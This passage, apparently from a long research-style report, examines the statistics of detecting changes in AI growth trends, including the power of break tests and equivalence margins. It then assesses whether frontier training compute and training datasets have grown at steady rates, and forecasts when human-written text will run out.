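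| Growth after the midpoint, starting from 5x a year | Chance of detecting the change |
|---|---|
| 4x | 11% |
| 3x | 37% |
| 2x | 83% |
| 1.5x | 97% |

If growth slowed from 5x to 4x a year, compute after five years would be lower by a factor of three, yet the test would miss the slowdown almost nine times out of ten. It would reliably detect a speed-up only if growth rose to about 12x a year.

These are favourable conditions. If the researcher had to search for the date, and Andrews's cut-off of 8.68 applied, growth would have to fall to roughly 1.5x for the test to have similar power. Recent breaks are even harder to detect. With a known break two years before the end of the data and a possible jump at the same date, only ten models remain to estimate the new slope, and the standard error doubles to 0.28. Even if growth stopped completely, the test would detect the change only about 70%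 of the time.

With data like these, a test would be expected to find no significant break whether growth stays at 5x or falls to 3x, so that result does not establish that the rate was constant.

### Testing for approximate constancy

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the rate was constant. Since no test can prove that d is exactly zero, the researcher first chooses a margin, δ, within which a change is too small to matter. The hypotheses are then

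H₀: |d| ≥ δ (the rate changed by an amount that matters)

H₁: |d| < δ (the rate was constant for practical purposes).

Drug regulators face the same problem when they assess whether a generic drug works like the original. Researchers have adapted the idea to tests for structural breaks. *Change point analysis in non-stationary processes* (2018) describes a proposal by Dette and Wied to test for a "relevant" change instead of any change. *Detecting structural breaks in eigensystems of functional time series* (2019) derives a test with the hypotheses reversed, as they are here.

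The simplest equivalence test uses two one-sided tests, with null hypotheses d ≤ −δ and d ≥ δ. Rejecting both at the 5% level means the 90% confidence interval for d lies between −δ and δ. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) gives a somewhat more powerful test for a single coefficient, but the interval is easier to report and check.

The margin should be based on how much forecast error is acceptable. If a forecaster can tolerate being off by a factor of three after five years, the margin is log₁₀ 3 divided by 5, or about 0.1 orders of magnitude a year. If growth was 5x a year before the break, this margin allows a rate between 4x and 6.3x a year after it.

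The 40 models can't support such a claim. Their 90% interval extends 0.23 (1.645 × 0.137) on each side of the estimate, so it would exceed the margin even if the estimated change were zero. If the rate was truly constant, the test would need a margin of 0.40 to have an 80% chance of confirming it. The researcher could then conclude only that growth after the break was between about 2x and 12.6x a year.

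A margin of 0.1 would require a standard error a quarter as large. That would take 640 independent models over the same eight years, or about 20 years of data at the present rate of five models a year. A longer series helps more than a denser one because trend lines with different slopes have more time to diverge.

### Problems with the data

The calculations so far assume a representative set of independent, accurately measured models. AI data violate these assumptions in several ways, some of which can produce a false break in the growth rate or hide a real one.

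If a running top ten starts with the first model in the dataset, the first ten models all qualify, however small, which can make early growth look too fast. Later models must exceed a rising threshold set by earlier ones, so the data points are not independent. The estimated growth rate also depends on how the frontier is defined. Epoch AI's older definition gives growth of 3.7x a year from 2010 to May 2024, while the running top ten gives 5.3x from the same database.

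Outliers near a suspected break can change the result by themselves. Including AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their training compute to simulate games, changes which kind of break best fits Epoch AI's frontier data. There is a reasonable case for leaving them out, but a researcher who decides this after seeing the results has in effect searched the data again. Stating the exclusion rule beforehand and reporting the results with and without the outliers is safer.

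Models from the same company often share chips, staff and a budget. Suppose the 40 models form ten groups of four, released close together, and the errors within each group have a correlation of 0.5. The variance is then 2.5 times as large (1 + 3 × 0.5), so the 40 models contain about as much information as 16 independent ones. Growth would have to fall from 5x to about 1.2x a year for the test to have 80% power. Resampling whole groups instead of single models in the bootstrap accounts for this dependence.

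Random errors in compute estimates add scatter and reduce statistical power, but a change in the estimation method can create an artificial break in the trend. For example, when Epoch AI studied what drove the growth of training compute, it had to guess the number format used to train some models, because the format affects chip speed. For some hardware, it assumed a faster format for models published after 22 June 2017. This is reasonable because new hardware and software arrived on that date, but it could add an artificial step to a series that began before then. Epoch AI's main analysis avoids the step by starting in 2018.

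Undisclosed models are a bigger problem if the largest and newest are the most likely to be missing, because growth then seems to slow at the end of the series. Missing details can distort a trend even among disclosed models. In the same study, the growth rates for chip speed, number of chips and training time multiply to about 3.6x a year. When Epoch AI used only models for which it knew all three, the product grew 4.3x a year, close to the 4.2x for training compute.

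The start date can also change the test result. If growth slowed in 2018, a series that starts in 2010 contains the break, but one that starts in 2019 does not. A researcher who looks at a plot and then starts the series where it becomes straight has searched for a break without reporting the search. Epoch AI repeated its study of the drivers with start dates from 2017 to 2019 and with the top 5, 10 and 15 models, and found broadly similar results. These checks are most convincing when they cover every reasonable choice, including those that weaken the conclusion.

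### A short procedure

1. Before looking at the series, write down which models count, the start date, any suspected break date and the largest change in slope that would not matter.
2. Fit a straight line to the logarithms and plot the residuals. Look for arches, jumps, outliers and long runs on one side of zero.
3. If there is a suspected date, test the change in slope there while allowing a jump in level. Otherwise, search the middle 70% of the data and obtain the p-value by repeating the search on simulated series with no break.
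4. Compare the simple, kinked, discontinuous and hyperbolic curves by BIC, counting the break date as a parameter. Then compare their forecasts with an expanding window and a horizon chosen in advance.
5. Bootstrap the slopes and the break date, resampling related models together. Repeat the break test with a method that allows for a random walk.
6. Calculate the smallest change that the test would have detected 80% of the time, and report it beside the result.
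7. Call the rate constant only if the 90% interval for the change in slope lies inside the margin from step 1. If the break test is not significant and the interval extends beyond the margin, report that the data can't settle the question.
8. Repeat the analysis with other definitions of the frontier, other start dates, and outliers both included and excluded.

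## Whether training compute has grown at a steady rate

Training compute has not grown at a steady rate over the whole history of machine learning. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated that it doubled about every 21 months from 1952 to 2010 (1.5x a year, close to Moore's law) and about every six months from 2010 to 2022. Forecasters need to know whether growth has been steady since about 2010, when researchers began to train networks with many layers on graphics chips. Successive studies have given very different answers.

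### OpenAI's 2018 trend

In 2018, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* compared the compute used to train well-known AI systems. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5x a year.

OpenAI saw several reasons for the trend to continue, including new AI chips and better methods for running many chips in parallel. It estimated that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million, far below the $1 trillion the world spent on computer hardware each year. But for compute to keep growing 11.5x a year, spending would have had to grow 7.7x a year even if chips gave 1.5x more computing power per dollar each year. At that rate, spending would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion in six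 years. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) called the pace astoundingly fast, and by the time of *AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), it was clear that it could not last long.

OpenAI's trend of 11.5x growth a year had failed by 2020. Extrapolated from AlexNet, it implied that the largest model of May 2020 would use about 130 million times as much training compute as AlexNet. GPT-3 used about 660,000 times as much, roughly 200 times less than the trend implied. *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) put the gap at around 100 times and estimated that a model on the trend line would have cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion to train, compared with $5 million to $12 million for GPT-3. By July 2025, the trend would have overestimated Grok 4's training compute by a factor of about 30,000. The average growth rate from AlexNet to Grok 4 was 5.1x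 a year.

OpenAI's trend failed partly because it rested on only 15 systems, and some of the most important estimates were uncertain. OpenAI's figures imply that AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5 × 10^20, more than 200 times lower. Using Epoch AI's estimate would reduce growth from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero to about 4.2x a year.

Even without AlphaGo Zero, some evidence points to very fast early growth. Epoch AI lists GNMT, a Google translation system from September 2016, at 6.6 × 10^21 FLOP, and growth from AlexNet to GNMT was about 11x a year. But OpenAI's similar estimate for GNMT includes a multiplier of about 32, because the version that Google deployed used an uncertain amount of extra data. The multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 100.

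### One trend or two

Sevilla and colleagues collected 123 milestone systems, several times as many as OpenAI had. For the period from AlexNet to December 2017, they found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. From then until February 2022, it was 4.5 months. A single line fitted through both periods gave a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than in either period alone.

| Period | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
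|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 3.7 months | 9.5x |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 4.5 months | 6.3x |
| Whole period | 5.7 months | 4.3x |

This is possible because the level fell between the two periods, from about 10^21 FLOP at the end of the first line to about 5 × 10^19 at the start of the second, a factor of 20. It fell because the later sample has twice as many models, many of them small, and not because companies cut their training runs by that much. A single line through all the data would therefore mix a change in growth with a change in which models the dataset includes.

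Sevilla and colleagues preferred to explain the data as two trends. In their account, a few companies began spending far more on flagship models in late 2015, starting with AlphaGo. Training compute for these flagship models then doubled about every ten months, or 2.3x a year, while compute for ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months. Mixing the two groups would make growth look too fast around 2016 and 2017, when the flagship models first appeared. OpenAI's data ended soon afterwards.

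The two-trend account fits the data, but Sevilla and colleagues picked the large-scale models by eye and then chose a cut-off that reproduced their selection. They had only 16 of these models, and the 95% interval for growth in training compute ran from 1.6x to 2.9x a year. They warned that the slower growth might be noise. If it was real, they thought it could reflect the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of building large clusters, limited budgets or large models that companies had kept secret.

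The overall growth rate fits later models better than the large-scale rate does. The largest models in the dataset used about 10^24 FLOP. Starting from there in February 2022, the large-scale rate of 2.3x a year gives about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP by July 2025, and Grok 4 used roughly 30 times that. Epoch AI puts the 2022 study's growth rate for all models at 4.4x a year, which gives 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, about a third of Grok 4's compute. OpenAI's extrapolation was far too high and the large-scale one far too low, although both were based on the biggest models, which forecasters care about most.

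### Tests for a slowdown

In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) tested whether the growth rate of training compute had changed. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, then compared the fit of a straight line with that of a kinked one. The kinked line fit better by 32 BIC points, well above the usual threshold of 10 for very strong evidence.

Lohn concluded that growth at the frontier was slowing, probably because larger models brought diminishing returns. He noted that the time between GPT releases had doubled twice, from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and that OpenAI said it was not training GPT-5. Another doubling would have put the next release in 2028, but GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, record training compute grew 3.9x a year. Lohn was right that growth had slowed from its pace in the 2010s, but it did not continue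 to slow.

Epoch AI repeated the test in 2024 with more data. The table compares a straight line with two alternatives, one with a kink alone and one with a kink and a jump in level at the same date. A negative BIC change favours the alternative over the straight line.

| Models | Growth, straight line | BIC change, kink | Later growth, kink | BIC change, kink and jump | Later growth, kink and jump |
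|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 4.1x | +6.2 | 5.6x | +9.5 | 4.6x |
| Top ten, with both AlphaGo systems | 5.3x | −37.9 | 3.3x | −44.2 | 4.4x |
| Top ten, without them | 5.3x | −20.9 | 4.2x | −19.2 | 4.8x |
| Top ten language models | 10.0x | −14.9 | 5.0x | −15.5 | 6.7x |

#### All notable models

For notable models, no alternative does reliably better than a constant growth rate, which is a straight line on a log scale. Hyperbolic growth scores 2.7 points worse. A line with one kink would have growth speeding up to 5.6x a year after December 2018, but the 90% interval for the date of the change covers almost ten years, from November 2013 to October 2023.

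The case for the straight line is weaker than its BIC score suggests. Epoch AI's published scores and p-values imply that it penalized the kinked line for three extra parameters, but a kink adds only two. With 333 models, each parameter adds 5.8 points to the BIC score, so correcting the count would reduce the kinked line's disadvantage from 6.2 points to 0.4, which is effectively a tie. Epoch AI says it can't rule out that growth accelerated.

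Recent data are too imprecise to show whether training compute is still growing at a steady rate. From February 2022 to May 2024, compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year, close to the long-run rate, but the 90% interval runs from 1.5x to 11.8x. Over five years, growth at the low end would multiply compute by about 8, and growth at the high end by more than 200,000. The interval implies a standard error of about 0.27 orders of magnitude a year. If growth had stopped in February 2022, a test with that much error would have missed the change about four times in ten.

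#### The ten largest models

There is strong evidence that growth among the top ten slowed around 2018. Excluding the two AlphaGo systems, the kinked line gives growth of 4.2x a year after the slowdown, with a 90% interval of 3.6x to 4.9x. The best estimate for the date of the kink is January 2018, but any time from October 2016 to August 2019 is plausible.

Including AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master lowers the estimate of later growth to 3.3x if the fitted curve has only a kink. A curve with a jump fits the same data better, by about six BIC points, and gives later growth of 4.4x.

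It may also depend on outdated compute estimates. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10^20 FLOP. With the new figures, AlphaGo Zero would rank fifth and AlphaGo Master tenth among the models released by then, so neither would stand out. Repeating the 2024 test with these figures would probably give similar results whether or not the two models were included, and the 3.3x estimate would then lose most of its support.

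The reason for the slowdown is less clear. Epoch AI suggests that early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so developers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Above about 10^22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which took longer to obtain. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. If it is right, the slowdown was a one-off, and growth before 2018 is a poor guide to growth since then.

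#### Language models

Training compute for the top ten language models grew faster until about mid-2020, when growth slowed to 5.0x a year (90% interval 3.1x to 7.3x). Language models had started far behind the largest systems in other fields and caught up around the time of GPT-3. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the frontier.

The size of this slowdown depends on the choice of curve. Allowing a jump in 2020 raises the estimate of later growth to 6.7x. The BIC scores of the curves with and without the jump differ by less than one point, which is too little to choose between them, and cross-validation slightly favours the curve with only a kink. Epoch AI summarises the result as 5x but accepts that the data are also consistent with growth of up to 7x.

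### How the definition of the frontier changes the answer

The number of models in the top group has little effect on the estimated growth rate. Epoch AI tried every cut-off from the top 5 to the top 20, and the straight-line growth rate stayed between 5.2x and 5.4x a year. How the rule for including models handles an outlier matters more.

Under Lohn's rule, one very large model can exclude almost every model that follows it. If AlphaGo Zero used about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, the next models needed at least 1.5 × 10^22 to count. In Epoch AI's current table, the first model after AlphaGo Zero to reach that level is Nvidia's Megatron-BERT, almost two years later. With the lower figure for AlphaGo Zero, GNMT would hold the record, the threshold would be only 6.6 × 10^20, and many more models from those two years would count.

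Sevilla and colleagues ran into the same problem when they looked only at record holders. Excluding the AlphaGo systems raised the number of models that set records after 2016 from seven to nine, because smaller models could then set records, and shortened the doubling time from 8.5 to 7.5 months. They advise against fitting trends to records because a few unusually expensive projects can dominate the results.

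The record for training compute also rises in bursts. In Epoch AI's current table, it rose only about threefold from GNMT in September 2016 to Megatron-BERT in September 2019, then 14-fold by GPT-3's release eight months later. It did not change after Gemini Ultra in December 2023 until Grok 3 raised it sevenfold in February 2025. Someone who measured growth only during one of these slow periods could easily have concluded that scaling had ended.

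A top-ten rule is less sensitive to a single outlier because a new model displaces only the smallest of the ten. The older rule that Sevilla and colleagues used compares each model with the average of its neighbours in time, so adding obscure small models to the database can change which large ones count as frontier models. The top-ten trend is therefore a better guide to how much compute leading developers use, and more relevant to forecasts of the largest run, than the trend in all notable models, which covers a wider field.

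### Chip speed, chip numbers and run length

Training compute can grow at a steady rate even while the growth rates of its components change. Epoch AI divided the growth in training compute since 2018 into three factors, using 63 frontier models. It excluded models made by further training an existing one.

| Factor | Yearly growth | 80% interval | Share of growth on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
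| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 33% |

The product of the three rates is below the 4.2x growth in total compute because some models are missing details. Utilisation, the share of a chip's maximum speed that a training run achieves, also rose about 1.1x a year, but Epoch AI had usable figures for only 22 models.

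Chip speed grows unevenly, rising when developers move to a new generation of chips and changing little in between. Epoch AI compared a stepped curve with a smooth exponential and found no significant difference in growth between the start and end of the period. That supports 1.41x a year as an average but doesn't mean chip speed rose at that rate every year. If chip speed stayed flat for two years and then doubled, its average growth would still be 1.41x a year. During the flat period, though, total compute would grow only about 3x a year unless developers used more chips or longer runs.

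A company that wants a much larger model than its last one can use more chips or run them for longer, so if one factor grows slowly, it has reason to increase another. Total compute could therefore grow more steadily than any single factor. But this works only while the other factors have room to grow. If run length stopped growing, for instance, the number of chips would have to grow 2.6x a year instead of 1.69x to keep total compute growing at the same rate.

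Epoch AI fitted one constant rate to each factor, so its results can't show whether developers have been making this kind of trade. The data may be too sparse to tell. For evenly spaced models, the standard error of a change in slope halfway through a period is four times that of a single slope fitted to the whole period. The interval for growth in the number of chips implies a standard error of about 0.04 orders of magnitude a year, so the standard error of a change would be about 0.16. If the number of chips per run had stopped growing halfway through, a test would have only about a 30% chance of detecting it.

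Prices are a more recent example of uneven growth. According to Epoch AI, computing power per dollar of AI chip spending has risen 1.49x a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came to account for most new spending. Extrapolating the price trend from either part of that period would have been badly wrong, even though training compute kept growing throughout.

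### Training compute in 2025 and 2026

Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard still reports growth of 5x a year since 2020 for the five largest language models, but this trend probably contains little information about whether the rate held in 2026. Growth of 5x a year from January 2020 to November 2026 would multiply compute by about 60,000. The dashboard reports an increase of roughly 10,000x, which 5x annual growth would have reached by autumn 2025.

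Epoch AI's table of notable models supports the same conclusion. Its last entry is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and it has no compute figure for GPT-5, so it can't show whether growth changed in the past year. Its overall growth rate since 2010 is also slightly uncertain, because the headline figure is 4.4x a year and a regression gives 4.7x.

The table allows a rough check on growth up to 2025. The geometric mean (the average on a log scale) of training compute for the five largest language models grew about 5x a year from July 2020 to December 2023. After that, it grew about 4x a year if the comparison ends with Grok 4 in July 2025, or 3.5x if it ends with the last entry two months later.

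The difference is well within the error, though it could be the start of a slowdown. Epoch AI's interval of 4x to 6x a year for growth since 2020 implies a standard error of about 0.21 orders of magnitude a year for a change in the growth rate halfway through the period. A test would therefore detect a fall from 5x to 3.5x only about 11% of the time, and a fall from 5x to 2.5x about 29% of the time. Growth would have to drop to roughly 1.3x for an 80% chance of detection.

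The compute estimates add further uncertainty. Epoch AI's table gives 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 3, but another Epoch estimate is 4.6 × 10^26. With the first estimate, compute grew 1.4x from Grok 3 to Grok 4 in less than five months, or about 2.5x a year. With the second, it grew 1.1x, or only 1.2x a year.

#### Chip sales

Sales of AI chips are better documented than individual training runs, and growth in the computing power sold has slowed from about 6x a year in 2023 to 2.5x since 2024. Training compute can grow faster than sales for a time. But if runs kept getting 1.4x longer each year and sales kept growing 2.5x, the largest run's share of the world's new chips would still have to rise about 1.4x a year for training compute to keep growing 5x.

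Training compute can grow faster than the supply of AI chips for several years while training runs use a small share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and no single training run uses all of a company's compute. Slower chip sales therefore do not show that growth in training compute has slowed too. But a steady trend in training compute could now depend on training runs taking a larger share of the world's compute, which cannot continue indefinitely.

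#### GPT-5 and reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the smaller training run to OpenAI's decision to put more resources into post-training (the stages after pretraining) on a smaller model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI was disappointed that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

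A running top five can easily miss a switch to smaller training runs. When a company releases a smaller model, its older and larger models stay on the list, so the total never falls. If every leading developer made the switch, the top-five trend would go flat, just as it would during a pause between large releases. Forecasters who care about the compute behind leading products would need to track each company's best model separately, but those series are very noisy. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found growth of 10.9x a year for the main GPT models, but with only five models the 90% interval ran from 4x to 63x.

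Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define. The model first generates attempts at a task, which takes about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters. Training on an attempt takes another 6N, as in pretraining, for a total of 8N per token. A discarded attempt still uses 2N per token, so an estimate that leaves out generation could miss a large part of the compute if developers discard most attempts.

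The AlphaGo systems raised the same problem, because most of their compute went into generating games to learn from. Leaving them out of the frontier trend was reasonable when such systems were unusual, but leading language models are now trained partly on data they generate themselves. Analysts will overestimate growth if they count this compute only for newer models, and underestimate it if they count only pretraining.

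Even a complete figure for the final model would leave out most of the compute used to develop it. Epoch AI, drawing on media reports, found that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, not for final training runs or serving users. A company could keep expanding its research compute while its final runs stayed the same size. The pace of algorithmic progress depends on growth in research compute, and growth in final runs is a poor proxy for that.

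### What developers would need to disclose

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing the total compute for each major model, with separate figures for pretraining, reinforcement learning and generating training data. They would also need to say whether the model builds on an earlier one, or analysts might count the same pretraining run twice or leave it out. Outsiders could check the total and see which factors explain its growth if developers also published the type and number of chips, the length of the run, the number format and the utilisation.

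An exact figure from each leading developer for the compute used in its largest training run could help show whether growth has slowed. If training compute had kept growing 5x a year from Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 4.2 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026. At 2.5x a year, the rate for chip sales, it would have reached about 1.7 × 10^27. These totals differ by a factor of only 2.5, which is similar to the error in many outside estimates, so analysts who have to infer compute from benchmark scores or company statements may not be able to tell which rate is right.

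Companies that consider the details of their training runs commercially sensitive could give them to an independent auditor, who could publish the size of the largest run each quarter without naming the model. The auditor would need to include unreleased models, since otherwise a decision to keep the largest models private would look like a slowdown. Full figures for runs since 2020 would allow a proper test for a change in growth, whereas a series that began in 2026 would take years to become long enough.

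## Whether growth in training data can be extrapolated

Companies that release open models, whose parameters anyone can download, often publish the number of training tokens, so figures for training data are often more exact than those for compute. But a token count doesn't measure how useful the tokens are, and the supply of human-written text is limited.

### How fast datasets have grown

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7x a year, which is higher than its researchers' earlier estimates. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla et al., 2022) found that datasets doubled every 15.8 months, or grew about 1.7x a year, and a 2024 version of the paper raised that rate.

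| Estimate | Yearly growth | Published interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.7x | 1.5x to 2.1x |
| 2024 | 2.4x | 1.9x to 3.0x |
| Current | 3.7x | none |

Nobody appears to have published a test for a break in the series that would confirm this apparent acceleration, and the choice of models could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's current table starts in 2010 and includes small models as well as large ones. It lists more than 20 language models from 2015 to 2020 that trained on two million words or fewer, and none since. When such models stop appearing, the average dataset size grows faster than the size of the largest datasets.

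The largest datasets grew more slowly than that from 2020 to 2025, by less than 3x a year on average. In the same table, the geometric mean of the five largest grew about 2.1x a year from GPT-3's release in May 2020 to the end of 2022, then 3.5x a year until Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. From then until August 2025 it grew about 3.7x a year, or 2.8x without OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Epoch AI lists that model at 150 trillion tokens, a figure it probably inferred from an estimate of the model's compute. The faster growth since 2022 may partly reflect the shift towards more tokens per parameter after the Chinchilla study. These periods are too short to establish whether the growth rate is constant.

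A formal test could also miss a large slowdown. With 40 models over five years and a scatter of 0.4 orders of magnitude, the standard error of a change in slope at the midpoint is about 0.18 orders of magnitude a year. If growth of 2.4x a year stopped completely halfway through, the test would detect the change only about 60% of the time.

The token counts that developers have disclosed since 2024 don't rise steadily.

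| Open model | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 30 trillion |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 15.5 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | August 2025 | 23 trillion |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | about 30 trillion |

The last figure adds the tokens from two rounds of training. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the Chinese company Moonshot AI made Kimi K2.5 by training Kimi K2 on another 15 trillion tokens of text, images and other media.

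The largest disclosed training token count grew 2.3x a year from Llama 3 to Qwen3. At that rate, it would have passed 60 trillion by January 2026, twice the total for Kimi K2.5. Growth may have slowed, or the developers with the largest datasets may just no longer disclose their sizes. The comparison leaves out gpt-oss-120b because OpenAI did not disclose its token count.

The series also mixes different quantities. Our World in Data (2026) defines dataset size as the number of distinct examples, however often a model sees each one. Developers usually report the number of tokens processed, which includes repeats. The 2022 paper counted words, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb is 0.8 English words per token, so switching from words to tokens would raise the figures by 25% even if the amount of data stayed the same. Even the records that Epoch AI labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three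 in either direction, an error larger than one year's growth.

### Estimating the stock of text

Villalobos and colleagues compare the stock of public human-generated text with the amount that the largest training runs use. They call the stock exhausted when a single run would use all of it.

To estimate the stock, they first estimate the number of pages in Google's index. They measure how often 100 chosen words appear in a sample of web pages, then look up how many results Google reports for each word. For example, if a word appears on 1% of sampled pages and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate is also 250 billion pages, with a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. At about 2,000 tokens a page, the median comes to 510 trillion tokens.

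Much of this text is too poor or repetitive to be useful. The 2024 version assumes that 10–40% of it remains after filtering, and that training on the same text several times can be worth up to five times as much as training on it once. If 20% remains and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens. Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, a summary of the 2024 version, gives the same central estimate, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

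The stock of internet data grows slowly. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, estimated that internet data grows about 7% a year, while the data used to train AI grows 200% a year, meaning it triples. Google's index has not grown steadily over the past decade. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that dead links may offset new pages, or that Google may limit the size of its index.

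### Projecting its use

For the amount of text used, Villalobos and colleagues give equal weight to two projections. One extends past dataset growth of 2.4x a year. The other starts from projected compute and assumes 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio from the Chinchilla study. Substituting N = D/20 into C = 6ND gives

D = √(20C/6).

A run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP would then use about 400 trillion tokens, roughly the projected stock for 2028. The combined forecast's median date for exhausting the stock is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. More recent compute figures give a similar date. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP, it would reach 5 × 10^28 FLOP in spring 2028.

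The equation also shows why growth in training data of 3.7x a year is hard to sustain. With a fixed number of tokens per parameter, compute would have to grow almost 14x a year (3.7²). If compute grows only 5x a year, tokens per parameter must rise 2.7x a year.

Developers often exceed the Chinchilla ratio because a smaller model trained on more data is cheaper to run. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, or about 1,600 for each of the 22 billion parameters active at a time, which is 80 times the ratio. The equation gives only 4 trillion tokens for the same compute.

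Training at k times the ratio multiplies data use by √k at the same compute. Training at five times the ratio would therefore exhaust the stock of data about a year earlier, and training at 100 times the ratio would exhaust it nearly three years earlier, in 2025. Qwen3 was trained at close to 100 times the ratio but didn't use up the stock, because its training took only about 1% as much compute as Grok 4's.

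### Why the forecast moved from 2024 to 2028

The 2022 version predicted that high-quality text would run out in 2024. It estimated the stock at about 10 trillion tokens, roughly half from web pages and half from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. Researchers then found that carefully filtered web text could outperform curated sources, which raised the estimate fivefold. Evidence that models can learn from the same text several times raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

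Together, these changes multiply the stock by a factor of 10 to 25. If datasets grow 2.4x a year, the stock lasts 2.6 to 3.7 years longer, which accounts for most of the move to 2028.

*Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos et al., 2022) was about right on how fast developers would use more data. Developers went on to build larger datasets after Llama 3 passed 10 trillion tokens in 2024, because the stock of high-quality text was much larger than the paper had estimated. The paper's 90% intervals for the date when that stock would run out end in 2025, more than two years before the revised median. The intervals allowed for uncertainty about the amount of high-quality text, but not for a change in what counted as high quality.

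### A worked example

If data grows by a factor g each year, a dataset of size D₀ reaches a stock S after

t = ln(S/D₀) / ln g years.

If compute grows 5x a year and data grows as its square root, data grows 2.24x a year. Starting from 15 trillion tokens at Llama 3's release, datasets would reach the stock of 300 trillion tokens in ln 20 / ln 2.24, or 3.7 years, at the start of 2028. If the stock also grows 7% a year, this would take about four months longer.

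The inputs are reasonable, but uncertainty about the stock matters a great deal.

| Yearly growth in data | Years to 100 trillion | Years to 300 trillion | Years to 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24x | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| 2.4x | 2.2 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| 3.7x | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes the benefit of repetition, so adding ln 4 / ln 2.24, or 1.7 years, for four passes over the text would count that benefit twice. Without repetition, the stock is 60 trillion to 150 trillion tokens, and datasets would reach it between early 2026 and early 2027 instead of in 2028.

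If developers ran out of new text, they could still make progress for a while by training larger models on the same dataset. Epoch AI estimates that the gains from this would eventually level off at the equivalent of about 100 times more compute under normal scaling. That equals nearly three years of compute growth at 5x a year, but getting the full gain would take much more than 100 times the compute.

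The researchers also did not treat the exhaustion date as a forecast of when AI progress would slow. In a 2022 poll, Epoch AI staff gave about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

### Repetition and other sources of data

Repeating text is the simplest way to stretch a limited supply, but the model learns less from each extra pass. The estimated gain of two to five times relies on a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. That study was done before any disclosed dataset reached 10 trillion tokens, so it is weak evidence for how well repetition works on the largest recent datasets.

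Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold about one quadrillion (10^15) tokens of private text. Training on this text would delay the exhaustion of training data by about a year and a half, but doing so would violate users' privacy, and competing companies control the text.

#### Images and video

Bengio and colleagues cite estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 tokens for video, and 10^17 tokens a year for data from internet-connected sensors. If a video token were worth as much as a text token and training data grew 2.24x a year, video would delay running out of data by about two to four years. Villalobos and colleagues, by contrast, judged in 2024 that the stocks of images and video were too small to prevent a bottleneck.

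Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) claims that training on text and images together improves a model's ability with both, but it favours adding images early and at a low ratio to text. This supports using images as a supplement, though it is little evidence of whether they could replace most of the text.

#### Synthetic data

AI models can also generate training data, potentially in huge volumes. OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024, or about 46 trillion tokens a year, which is more than any dataset in the table of open models. The difficulty is the quality of the generated data. Genewein and colleagues cite evidence that models repeatedly trained on their own output stop improving or get worse, but they also cite several methods that have succeeded by selecting or modifying the data.

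Synthetic data works best when a computer can check the answers, as in mathematics and programming. For tasks such as creative writing or strategic planning, Bengio and colleagues warn that errors can build up from one generation of models to the next. Researchers are testing whether separate models can check the output on such tasks, which would greatly widen the use of synthetic data.

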